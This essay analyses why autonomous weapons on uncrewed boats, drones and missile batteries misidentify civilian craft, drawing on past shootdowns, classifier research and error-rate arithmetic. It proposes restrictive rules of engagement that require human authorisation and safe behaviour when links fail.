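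It seems reasonable to let uncrewed boats ask questions and give information, such as "this boat has no crew, please pass to the north". Orders to stop or turn should come from a person speaking through the boat's radio, except to prevent an immediate collision. Threats and warning shots should always come from a person. These limits would slow responses somewhat, but the time budget suggests that a person can usually join soon enough if the boat alerts them early.

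The case for letting a machine issue challenges is much weaker in the air. If an interceptor's signals conflict with radio instructions from anyone else, the airliner's crew must obey the interceptor while asking for clarification. National guidance such as AirNav Ireland's *ENR 1.12 Interception Of Civil Aircraft* (2026) repeats this rule. An uncrewed interceptor that picked the wrong airliner could therefore lead it off its assigned course while the air traffic controller was telling the pilots to stay on it. Software can still help by finding the flight number and asking air traffic control to relay a message over a frequency the pilots are already listening to.

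## Why identification is harder for an autonomous system

On 12 December 1988, during an exercise north-west of Hawaii, a US Navy F/A-18 fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile at an empty target ship. The missile carried no explosive. It hit the Jagvivek, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and killed one of the crew.

The navy said that the freighter had entered restricted waters and that the navy had given notice of the exercise four days earlier. The captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said that the missile range had given him a course to steer and, 40 minutes before the missile hit, had told him he was clear of the area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). The ship may therefore not have strayed. Whoever was at fault, the effort to keep ships out of the area had already failed when the pilot fired. He was beyond visual range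 of both ships, so only the missile's radar could have kept the missile from hitting the freighter.

A Harpoon missile flies towards the place where the launching crew expects the target to be. At a preset distance it switches on a radar in its nose, searches, and locks on to a target, according to the reference entry *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself. No step checks whether the ship it locks on to is the one the pilot meant to hit. The navy said that the seeker guided on the freighter "instead of the original target", as quoted in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988).

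This design makes more sense in the open ocean, where the target may well be the only ship in view. The navy wanted the Harpoon for sinking warships there, according to FAS, an American research organisation. Switching the radar on late also keeps the search area small. But in another launch mode the crew gives only a direction, and the radar scans 45 degrees to either side from the start. Ten miles ahead of the missile, that sector is 20 miles wide, enough to take in a whole shipping lane.

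Longer flights make the problem worse. A missile flying at 500 knots takes half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles, and in that time a ship at 20 knots can move ten miles and another can take its place. The navy's anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile was short-lived partly because the fleet could not identify ships several hundred miles away, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval weapon choice*. A version of the Harpoon that entered service in 2017 has a two-way data link and can be told to abort, which would help in a case like the Jagvivek's if somebody noticed the mistake in time.

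Current software can do far more than the Harpoon's seeker. It can compare a camera or radar image with thousands of labelled examples and name the type of ship. But it still has several weaknesses that affect a crew less or not at all.

### Contacts that fit none of the classes

An image classifier learns a set of classes from labelled examples and assigns each new image to one of them. If its classes are warship, tanker and fishing boat, it will label a dredger as one of the three. Engineers call this the open-set problem. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025), which is about recognising drones by their radio signals, defines it formally. All the training examples come from a set of known classes, but once the classifier is in use, some contacts come from outside that set. A good classifier should label contacts from the known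 classes correctly and label all others "unknown".

An ordinary classifier can't do this because of how it calculates its answer. It gives each class a raw score and then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, usually with a formula called softmax:

share of class k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose an image scores 4 for tanker, 1 for warship and 0 for fishing boat. The formula gives tanker about 94%. Suppose another image fits every class badly and scores −2, −5 and −6. The differences between the scores are the same, so the formula gives tanker 94% again. The percentage shows only how much better one class fits than the others, so a contact that fits none of them can still get a high percentage.

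Training data leave out many kinds of civilian craft. *A Survey on SAR ship classification using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a dataset with 16 classes of ship in which three classes make up 95% of the images. Researchers often respond by using only the three to five largest classes, so their classifiers are not trained on the rest. In the air, new and modified drones keep appearing, according to *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026).

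Software can try to detect unfamiliar contacts by measuring how uncertain its classifications are. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on satellite radar images from two public datasets. FUSARShip had 2,626 images that showed details about 1.5 metres across, and OpenSARShip had 7,267 that showed only details about 20 metres across. Both contained cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. The researchers trained six models on two of these classes at a time, then tested them on all three.

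The table shows the chance that a ship from the missing class received a higher uncertainty score than a ship from a familiar class. Random scores would give 50%. Each figure is the best result among the six models.

| Class left out of training | FUSARShip, softmax | FUSARShip, distance | OpenSARShip, softmax | OpenSARShip, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships | 63% | 60% | 46% | 58% |
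| Fishing boats | 42% | 66% | 75% | 83% |
| Tankers | 43% | 88% | 58% | 48% |

"Distance" measures how far an image lies from the average of each class the model was trained on. It was usually the better method, but it was no better than guessing for tankers in OpenSARShip. With softmax, the models tended to give higher confidence scores to the fishing boats in FUSARShip, which were left out of training, than to the ships they had trained on. These figures also overstate how well the methods would work for a navy, which would have to choose its model before knowing which class was missing.

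### Images from an unfamiliar place

A type of ship that a classifier was trained to recognize can look different in images from another sensor or another sea. Radar images are especially prone to this problem. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists changes in sensor, resolution and viewing angle among the causes, along with differences between simulated training images and real ones.

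Awais and colleagues measured the effect by training on one dataset and testing on the other. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each class, so a model gains little by being good only at the most common class. With three classes, guessing gives 33%. The best model scored 73% when trained and tested on FUSARShip. Its score fell to 37% when trained on FUSARShip and tested on OpenSARShip, and to 32% when the datasets were swapped. It recognised no fishing boats in either of these cross-dataset tests.

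A model can fail like this and still have a passable accuracy score. Another of the models, trained on OpenSARShip and tested on FUSARShip, got 64% of the ships right by calling nearly everything a cargo ship, because cargo ships make up 64% of the ships in FUSARShip.

Switching from one satellite to another was a severe test, and the researchers retrained only the last part of each model. An arms manufacturer would presumably train on images from its own sensor. None of the classes was military, so the study doesn't measure how often software would mistake a fishing boat for an attack boat. It does show that a model's good result on one set of images is weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

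Detection software sometimes learns to recognise the wrong thing. A moving boat's wake is longer and easier to see than its hull, so a detector may come to rely on the wake. In *Hull First, Wake Second*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 10,000 camera images from three public datasets. They scored detectors by average precision, which rewards finding vessels and penalises false alarms. YOLO11-m, a widely used detector, scored 57.3 overall but only 45.5 on vessels with little or no wake. It also reported a vessel 109 times where there was only wake-like water.

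The researchers then built a detector that gives priority to the hull. It scored 61.8 overall and 54.6 on vessels with little or no wake, and cut the false detections to 62. This suggests that training can reduce the fault, though the developers were testing their own method. The remaining gap matters for civilians because a fishing boat hauling its nets is nearly stationary and leaves little wake. If a detector misses the boat until it starts its engine, the boat will appear on the screen as a new contact, close by and accelerating.

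Fog, rain, darkness and reflections cause ships' vision systems to miss vessels and raise false alarms, according to the survey *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026). Small boats are the hardest to detect because many neural networks shrink the image in stages. If a network shrinks an image 32-fold, a boat 20 pixels long ends up smaller than one cell of the final grid. Infrared cameras help somewhat in the dark. But *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026) notes that the fishing boats in its dataset give off little heat and pitch a lot, which makes them harder to pick out than cargo ships.

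More varied training images would help, but developers may undo the benefit if they test the system in only one environment. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the hypothetical example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it until it passes there, it may get worse in the tropics without anybody noticing. A patrol boat adjusted this way off California and then sent to the Gulf could have the same problem.

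### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of all the contacts the software labels with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be labeled correctly. An officer reading a display will naturally interpret the score this way, and a programmer may write a rule that depends on the score being well calibrated.

Calibration can fail even if the images look exactly like the training images, because the mix of contacts has changed. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of each class so that the training set includes enough examples of rare ones. Suppose that half the training images show attack boats and half show civilian boats, and that the software is perfectly calibrated on that mix. A score of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1 that the boat is an attack boat. Because the two classes were equally common in training,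 this also means that an attack boat is nine times as likely as a civilian boat to produce such an image. If only one boat in 1,000 at sea is hostile, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 to 999, so a boat with a 90% score has less than a 1% chance of being hostile.

Programmers can correct for this if they know the real mix, but changes in the images are harder to correct. When Wang and colleagues weakened the wakes, YOLO11-m's confidence in real vessels fell by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the hulls had not changed. Recalibrating for a new area requires correctly labelled images from that area, which nobody is likely to have in the first days of a war.

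A sailor's confidence can also be badly calibrated, as happened on the Vincennes. But sailors usually know when they are looking at a kind of boat they have never seen before, and can say so. Most classifiers can't do that unless their developers have added a separate test for unfamiliar images, and the results above suggest that these tests are still unreliable.

### Small sensors and shared hulls

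A destroyer's crew can compare data from several radars with IFF replies, radio intercepts, camera images and the view from its helicopter. A 24-foot uncrewed boat may have only a navigation radar and some cameras, all mounted a few feet above the water. Their low position gives the boat less time to identify an approaching vessel. With an antenna 10 feet up, its radar can detect a skiff that stands 4 feet out of the water at no more than about six nautical miles, compared with 11 for an antenna at 50 feet. At 40 knots, the skiff would cover those distances in about nine and 17 minutes. Waves and a wooden hull would reduce both detection ranges, and the skiff must come much closer before a camera can show what kind of boat it is.

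Many small civilian boats don't broadcast on AIS, so a machine guarding a port has to judge them mostly by how they look and move.

Appearance does not help an autonomous system tell attackers from civilians when both use the same type of hull. The Houthis have attacked ships with converted patrol boats, purpose-built craft and converted fishing skiffs, according to *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), and the skiffs resemble the fishing boats that work the same coast every day. Human crews have also mistaken civilian boats for military ones. In the Gulf in the late 1980s, a US frigate fired on a 30-foot fishing skiff, the Al Hudei, and killed one of its three crew. Witnesses said the Americans had taken it for an Iranian gunboat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Error Alleged in Gulf Attack*. Ukraine's converted light aircraft create the same identification problem in the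 air.

If a hostile boat and a fishing boat look identical, an image has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence of which one it shows. Better cameras and more training won't change that. Suppose software detects 95% of purpose-built attack boats, but half of all attackers use fishing skiffs. If it treats every skiff as a fishing boat, it will detect only 47.5% of attackers. If its owner lowers the threshold enough to detect the attackers in skiffs, it will also label the fishing fleet hostile.

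*When appearance and motion disagree* evaluates whether software can detect disguised boats by comparing how a boat moves with what is normal for the type of boat it appears to be. One converted patrol boat reached 45 knots carrying a 454-kilogram warhead, a very odd speed for a fishing boat. But an attacker can go slowly until the end. If it mixes with fishing boats at 8 knots and accelerates to 40 when it is one nautical mile away, the check leaves 90 seconds to react.

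### Losing the link and losing position

An uncrewed boat needs a working radio link to ask a person for help or look up an unfamiliar aircraft in a traffic database. Hills, damaged antennas and enemy jamming can all cut that link. Wood and colleagues write that onboard targeting software can be used to take over when a weapon loses contact with its operator. Militaries find this attractive because an enemy could otherwise disable the weapon just by jamming it. For civilians, it means the machine is most likely to decide alone when it has the least information.

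Outside information can correct a mistake that nobody on board has noticed. When the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets in December 2024, the first clear warning outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, he noticed that a contact the ship had treated as an anti-ship missile had friendly "blue tracks" on it. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The call came too late for the jet the cruiser had hit, but an autonomous system that has lost its communications link would not receive such a call.

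A database that has stopped updating may be more dangerous than no database. An airliner at 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute. A system might match a radar contact to a known flight only if the two positions are within five nautical miles of each other. If the data link fails and the software keeps using the last position it received, the airliner will stop matching after 40 seconds. The software might then record the airliner as having no flight plan, which looks suspicious, when it actually lacks current information. Designers therefore need to make the software record "no such flight" and "could not check" as separate results.

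The system's calculated position may also be wrong. Many proposals for controlling autonomous weapons rely on a geographic limit, such as a box on the chart outside which the weapon may not fire. The software can apply such a limit only to the position it has calculated, so an error in that position could let the weapon fire outside the box.

Suppose a shipping lane begins three nautical miles east of the box, and a navigation error places the boat five miles west of its true position. When the boat is really four miles east of the box, inside the lane, its software places it one mile inside the box. The software calculates each contact's position by adding the radar's distance and bearing to the boat's own position, so it places the tankers around the boat inside the box as well. Everything has shifted by the same amount, so nothing in the radar picture looks wrong.

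Interference with satellite navigation, which is now common in some of these waters, can cause such an error. So can loss of the satellite signal, because the boat may then have to estimate its position from its speed and heading. If it doesn't detect a current of one knot, it will drift a mile each hour, and after three hours the gap between the box and the lane will be gone.

An error in heading rotates the picture instead of shifting it. The launcher near Tehran in 2020 was off by more than 100 degrees, but a much smaller error can matter, since an error of two degrees misplaces a contact 30 miles away by about one mile.

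The boat can check its position by comparing its radar picture with a charted coastline, or the depth under its hull with charted depths. Neither check works well far from land in deep water. A simpler precaution is to shrink the box in which the boat may fire as uncertainty about its position grows. If its position could be wrong by two miles, it should treat the outer two miles of the box as forbidden. If the possible error exceeds half the width of the box, the boat may not fire at all.

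### The arithmetic of scale

Even a low error rate produces frequent mistakes in heavy traffic. Software with a false-hostile rate of 0.1% labels one civilian contact in 1,000 as hostile. In a busy strait with 2,000 civilian contacts a day, it would mislabel two a day, or about 730 a year. If a supervisor caught nine in ten of these mistakes, one would still get through every five days.

In peacetime there may be no hostile contacts for months, and every "hostile" label during that time is wrong. If a war brought two hostile contacts a day and the software detected 95% of them, about half of its "hostile" labels would still be on civilian aircraft or ships.

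Proving that a system is much better than this takes a surprising number of trials. Suppose that a test has n independent trials and produces no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

p ≈ 3 / n

With 95% confidence, 1,000 trials without an error show only that the error rate is below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, the software needs three million trials without an error, which would take more than four years at 2,000 contacts a day. If it makes a single mistake, the total rises to about 4.7 million. Strictly speaking, each software update that affects identification also restarts the count.

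An error rate of one in a million is not too strict a standard, because a site with 2,000 contacts a day would still have one falsely labeled hostile every 500 days on average, and ten such sites would together have one every 50 days.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three million video frames of the same 500 ships are closer to 500 trials than to three million. Engineers can run millions of simulated encounters in a week, but the result bounds the error rate only in the simulation. If the simulated sea contains no boats with broken lights or sleeping crews, the test does not measure how the system handles them.

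We don't know the corresponding rate for human crews, so this arithmetic doesn't prove that machines are worse. No navy requires watch officers to identify three million contacts before they stand watch. But navies have decades of experience with how officers behave in unfamiliar situations, and they have no such experience with a new version of a program.

### Copies of one program

A hundred copies of one program may all make the same mistake about the same kind of contact, which a hundred human crews will not do. This is because the same software gives the same answer when it receives the same input.

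Suppose a hundred patrol boats each meet a new type of fishing boat one morning. If each human crew independently has a 1% chance of calling it hostile, one crew will get it wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in a million. Now suppose all hundred boats run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that the program has learned to classify the new type as hostile. The average is still one error, but there is a 99% chance that none of the boats makes the mistake and a 1% chance that nearly all of them do.

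When one crew makes a mistake, a navy can usually learn from it and warn the others, but copies of a program may all make the same mistake before anyone has understood it. The Patriot software that misclassified the Tornado in 2003 posed some of this danger, since other friendly aircraft were flying similar descents. Crews aren't fully independent either, since they share training and intelligence warnings. One crew can also repeat its own mistake, as the Gettysburg's did.

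An advantage of shared software is that a single correction repairs every copy. A navy can also replay the recorded data and reproduce the fault, which it can't do with a tired officer's mistake. This is a reason to stop the whole fleet from using a program after its first serious mistake, though doing so in wartime might leave many ships undefended at once.

Buying different programs is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Awais and colleagues took six models that differed in design and earlier training data, trained them all to classify ships using OpenSARShip images, and tested them on FUSARShip. Every model recognised fewer than 1% of the fishing boats. If rival manufacturers train on the same public images, their products may well fail on the same boats.

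Two identical machines that classify a contact the same way provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, in testing, running a hundred copies of a program on the same ship from the same angle counts as one trial.

### Remedies and their limits

An "unknown" class is the most direct answer to the open-set problem. The software sets a threshold for how unfamiliar a contact may be and labels anything beyond it unknown. But a strict threshold also rejects many ordinary contacts. If the software calls 10% of 2,000 daily contacts unknown, a person has to look at one about every seven minutes. Developers can collect the rejected images and train on them, but a network that learns new classes can get worse at recognizing old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The label also has to lead to the right action. An operator on the Vincennes tagged Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy",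 a label that presumed an unidentified aircraft was hostile.

Requiring separate sensors to agree can reduce errors much further. Suppose a camera and a radar each wrongly label one civilian contact in 1,000 as hostile. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel only one contact in a million, or one every 500 days at 2,000 contacts a day. But if the radar is also wrong in 10% of the cases where the camera is, both will mislabel one in 10,000, or one every five days. The benefit therefore depends almost entirely on how often the sensors fail together. A camera and an infrared sensor both work poorly in fog, for example, while a camera and a radar share fewer weaknesses.

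Requiring two sensors to agree also makes the system miss more attackers. If each sensor recognises 90% of hostile contacts and the sensors fail independently, both will recognise only 81%. A commander under frequent attack may not accept that, and a small boat may not carry two suitable sensors.

Live traffic feeds are excellent for clearing airliners, because software can match a contact to a flight faster than a sailor with a paper list. They are much less useful for contacts missing from the feed, and most small boats will never be listed. If 5% of 2,000 daily civilian contacts have no entry, the system will have 100 unmatched civilian contacts a day, compared with perhaps two attackers.

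Finally, civilian craft could carry markings designed for machines to read. The Geneva Conventions already provide for the red cross and related emblems, and medical units may also use radio signals and radar beacons. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose a version for autonomous weapons. For a hospital, it would work like this:

1. The hospital transmits a radar signal that marks it as protected.
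2. The weapon receives the signal and works out where it came from, using satellite navigation for its own position.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is registered there.
4. It sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital.
5. If the tag answers, the weapon breaks off and leaves the area.

The combination makes false markings harder to use, but it relies on the weapon's link and correct position, the two things it is most likely to lose. Hinck and colleagues suggest referring unclear cases to a person, which also needs a link. The tag's reply may also come too late. Its range varies from a few metres to several kilometres, and a missile as fast as the Harpoon covers about 306 metres a second.

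Older weapons would need new equipment to read the markings, and their owners would have to want to install it. Registering a location protects it only if the information reaches the people firing and restrains them. Hinck and colleagues cite the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which happened even though the parties had received the hospital's coordinates.

The scheme might suit wounded soldiers less well than merchant ships and airliners, which have power, antennas and registration numbers. It would help small boats most, since they often have no AIS, but their owners would need a cheap device and a reason to trust it. A deliberate attacker could also use the marking to locate a ship, as with AIS.

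The marking would be good evidence that a craft is civilian even if many attackers copied it. Suppose that one contact in 1,000 is hostile, that 90% of civilian craft carry the marking, and that half of all attackers carry a false one. Only about one marked contact in 1,800 would then be hostile. However, a weapon that spared every marked craft would leave the defender exposed to half the attackers. About one unmarked contact in 200 would be hostile, so if navies treated a missing marking as a sign of hostility, nearly all the craft they suspected would still be civilian. Most of those would probably belong to the people least able to afford the device.

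## What rules of engagement for a machine should say

No remedy for misidentification works every time, so somebody has to decide in advance what an armed machine may do about a contact its software may have mislabelled. For human crews, commanders make such decisions in the rules of engagement (ROE). The ROE for real operations are generally secret, and the best public substitute is the menu of model rules in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which any country can adapt.

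### How ROE for people are built

ROE can govern where units may go and which capabilities they may use, as well as the use of force. The handbook's rules are prohibitions, restrictions and permissions, sorted into numbered series on subjects such as warning shots, disabling fire and zones. Drafters pick the rules that suit the mission and fill in the blanks marked "SPECIFY", for example with a range or a type of weapon.

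Cole and colleagues' handbook requires every set of ROE to include rules on individual self-defence, unit self-defence, the protection of others, warnings, and carrying weapons. In an armed conflict, drafters must add rules on military objectives and neutrals. The series of rules on identifying targets is optional, and the handbook suggests it for air operations but not for maritime ones. Drafters would probably find it anyway, because the handbook asks them to check the whole menu of rules, but it should be compulsory for a machine.

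Under the handbook's "restrictive" approach, commanders must assume that they have no authority for an action the ROE do not mention, except in self-defence. This approach suits a machine well, apart from the self-defence exception. The handbook leaves individual and unit self-defence unlimited unless a rule specifically limits them, and some countries treat defending the unit as an obligation. Even in self-defence, force is allowed only when peaceful alternatives have failed, are unavailable or are inadequate, and it must stop when the threat does.

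ROE also specify who may authorise what. A senior commander can "retain" a rule, meaning nobody below may use it without that commander's approval. The approval can cover a single case, or a set period, area or mission. Subordinates may tighten the rules they receive but never loosen them, and an officer who finds a rule unclear must ask for clarification immediately. A machine won't detect that a rule is unclear and will apply it as its programmers interpreted it.

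The handbook's model checklist for attacks has ten questions to answer before permission to attack. The first two are whether the ROE allow the attack and whether the target is on a no-strike list, and software could look up both answers. Most of the others, such as whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, need judgement. None of the ten is directly about how sure the attackers are that the target is what they think it is. Human planners have usually dealt with that before they reach the checklist, but for a machine it should be the first question.

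### Words that leave the decision to a person

Several common phrases in ROE work only because a person interprets them. The most important is "hostile intent." Cole and colleagues require both capability and intention, and they warn that "no checklist of indicators" can settle it conclusively. Their examples of indicators include aiming a weapon, adopting an attack profile, coming within weapon range, and failing to respond to a query or warning. An airliner or a fishing boat can appear to do the last three. An officer can treat the indicators as examples, but a programmer who encodes them is likely to produce the kind of conclusive checklist that Cole and colleagues say is impossible.

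The phrase "reasonable certainty" is also open to interpretation. In 2003, American troops in Iraq carried a card that required them to be reasonably certain that a target was a legitimate military one. One officer might fire at 80% certainty and another only at 95%, and both could claim to have followed the card. Software that compares a score with a threshold needs one number, and whoever picks it sets the standard for every machine in the fleet.

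The handbook also requires warnings "where time and operational circumstances permit". Time is easy to encode, because the software can compare the minutes left with the minutes a crew would need to hear a call and turn. "Operational circumstances" could mean almost anything, such as a need to stay hidden or a distress call on the same channel.

This vagueness is useful because it lets a sensible officer hold fire when the wording would allow a shot. The captain of the Vincennes did so for ten miles after the aircraft passed the limit he had announced. A machine cannot exercise that judgement, so its rules should be narrower than a crew's.

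### The limits that governments have set

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons makes the people who authorise or operate such a weapon responsible for following the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. According to Work, the weapon must also stop or ask an operator before continuing if it cannot complete an engagement in the time its commander intended.

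Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed it with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. Their criticism is fair in one respect, because a duty to use "appropriate" judgement has no obvious minimum. But a general directive cannot specify what a particular boat may do in a particular strait, so the ROE must do so.

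The directive may soon change. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which cites The Washington Post. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that Trump's memorandum also speeds up military adoption of AI, so the revision seems more likely to loosen the policy than to tighten it. Congress may tighten it instead. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

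A policy also doesn't guarantee that engineers will follow it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, if a navy's software mislabels fishing boats, the navy will be slow to find out unless it monitors the software after deployment.

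International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties generally decide by consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. IANS reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the final day removing safeguards that required autonomous weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", and people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The text still says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but that general statement matters less to a fishing crew than the deleted requirement for human review.

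The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states had formally proposed negotiations. China suggested in 2022 banning only weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop them after launch, and few navies would want such a weapon.

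The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The restrictions it suggested in a 2021 position paper include limiting the area, duration and type of target, and allowing use only where there are no civilians. Taken strictly, the last restriction would rule out autonomous fire in any busy strait.

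### Eight rules for an armed machine

The rules below are a model set for a boat, drone or missile battery that can fire on its own. They restrict only the machine, so a person could still fire its weapons under the ordinary rules of engagement.

1. The machine may use force only inside a set area, during a set period and against listed classes of target.
2. It may not use force against an unknown contact.
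3. It may treat a contact as hostile only on positive evidence from at least two independent sources.
4. Silence is never sufficient, however many signals or answers are missing.
5. If a crew would have time to comply, the machine must challenge them before it uses force.
6. Where the weapon could reach civilian traffic, a named person must authorise its use.
7. If the machine loses its link or an accurate position, it makes its weapons safe and follows a harmless plan that its commander has set.
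8. It must break off as soon as any of these conditions fails.

**Area, time and target class.** American autonomous weapons have always had limits on area, time and target class, according to Work. A library of approved targets restricts what they may attack, and planners restrict where and how long they search. LOCAAS, the missile that the Pentagon never fielded, would have searched 62 square miles at its full range. The limits matter because a machine meets more civilians as its area and time grow. If four civilian boats an hour cross its area, it meets eight on a two-hour patrol and nearly 2,900 in a month. An enemy who works out the limits can wait just outside them, which will tempt commanders to draw the area too large. They would do better to have a person handle whatever falls outside the limits.

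**Unknown contacts.** The machine should not attack a contact it cannot identify. The law's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt already points towards this rule, and the USS Vincennes had labelled Iran Air Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy" before shooting it down. However, a new type of attack craft will be unknown the first time it appears, so the machine will not stop the first attack. This is a serious drawback in a war where both sides keep modifying their drones, but unfamiliar contacts are also the ones that software is worst at classifying. Developers who want the machine to be useful could also make the software guess so that it labels fewer contacts unknown, which would follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

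**Positive evidence** is something present that civilian craft rarely show, such as a missile-guidance radar, a mounted gun or a launch. Two sources are independent if no single fault could mislead both. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 would have failed this test, which needs two positive sources, because it had only a matching flight profile, which was positive, and a missing IFF reply, which was not. A boat facing an attacker in a fishing skiff would also fail the test, so the rule gives up on stopping that attacker automatically. That is a limitation worth accepting to spare the rest of the fishing fleet.

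A machine should not count silence as evidence for unlocking a weapon. This rule is needed even when the rules of engagement require positive evidence, because developers often combine evidence into a total score, and enough missing signals could add up to "hostile". Cole and colleagues list a failure to respond as a possible sign of hostile intent, which is reasonable for an officer who can also consider why nobody answered. In a port where nearly every civilian broadcasts, silence may be real evidence, and the machine can still use it to point a camera or alert a supervisor.

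A warning gives a confused crew the chance to turn away, but it also reveals the machine's position and may prompt an attacker to strike sooner. The risk is small for a patrol boat with its lights on but large for one hiding from an enemy fleet, and the law doesn't require a warning before an attack on an enemy warship. The rule requiring a warning should therefore exempt contacts that a person has confirmed as enemy warships. The rule doesn't apply to missiles, which have no crew to warn.

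The rules should name the person who decides whether to fire, and the handbook's device of retaining a rule mostly achieves this. That person should be the officer on duty at that hour, with the name recorded before any shot, because a rule that gives the decision to "the command" can leave nobody making it. When a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant White in 2003, apparently nobody had decided to fire. Incoming missiles arrive too quickly for the officer to decide on each shot, but the officer can check the traffic and approve an anti-missile mode for the next hour, much as the handbook allows approval for a set period.

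An officer who has only the machine's label to go on will usually agree with it. The officer therefore needs a source of information that the machine doesn't have, such as a live air-traffic picture or a phone line to the port. Without one, the officer should refuse permission to challenge or attack.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive already forbade semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to choose new targets after losing communications. Extending this ban to every weapon on the machine would let an enemy disarm it by jamming, so a navy's boats could be unarmed whenever it needs them. It seems reasonable to make an exception for an anti-missile mode that an officer has already approved, letting it run for the rest of its approved hour, because it depends on the machine's own radar and not on its position on a chart.

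**Breaking off.** The handbook's checklist ends with a duty to keep monitoring and reassess the attack even after it has been approved. The operator near Tehran did not do this before firing again at Flight 752. A machine should go through every rule again before each shot. If the rules no longer permit the attack, it should break off and divert any missile in flight if it can. An attacker could exploit this by turning away and coming back closer, but the machine can keep tracking the contact and stay in touch with its supervisor after breaking off.

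### Self-defence without a crew

Cole and colleagues distinguish the defence of an individual, a unit, specified other people, and the nation. An uncrewed boat isn't an individual. It may count as a unit, but then a right that exists largely to save sailors would protect only equipment. The boat fits much better under the handbook's separate rules for using force to protect property. The handbook notes that some national laws restrict deadly force for that purpose.

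The threshold for force should therefore be higher when the defending vessel has no crew. Suppose a contact might be carrying three fishermen, and an attack by it would destroy an uncrewed patrol boat worth $3 million. At $13 million per life, the earlier formula requires a 93% chance that the contact is hostile before the boat uses force. If the boat had five sailors on board, and we ignore the value of the hull, the threshold would be only 38%. These figures are meant only to compare the two cases, since 38% is far too low to be a lawful standard.

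Governments have sometimes reasoned this way. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing perhaps 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. US weapons policy is less consistent, since it exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vessels from senior review, as well as those that defend crewed ships.

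The obvious objection is that a craft that never defends itself invites capture. A Chinese crew picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines in 2016, and Iranian forces took two surface drones in 2022. The United States got all three back, but a rival might keep an armed boat long enough to copy its weapon, codes and targeting software.

An uncrewed boat can still resist boarding without shooting. It can outrun most boats, call for help, lock its weapon and erase its codes. As a last resort it can flood itself, slowly enough for anyone who has boarded it to leave. An explosive charge would sink it faster but might kill them. These measures will sometimes fail and the navy will lose a boat, but uncrewed boats are meant to be expendable. In wartime the problem is smaller, because forces may attack an identified enemy boarding party without relying on self-defence.

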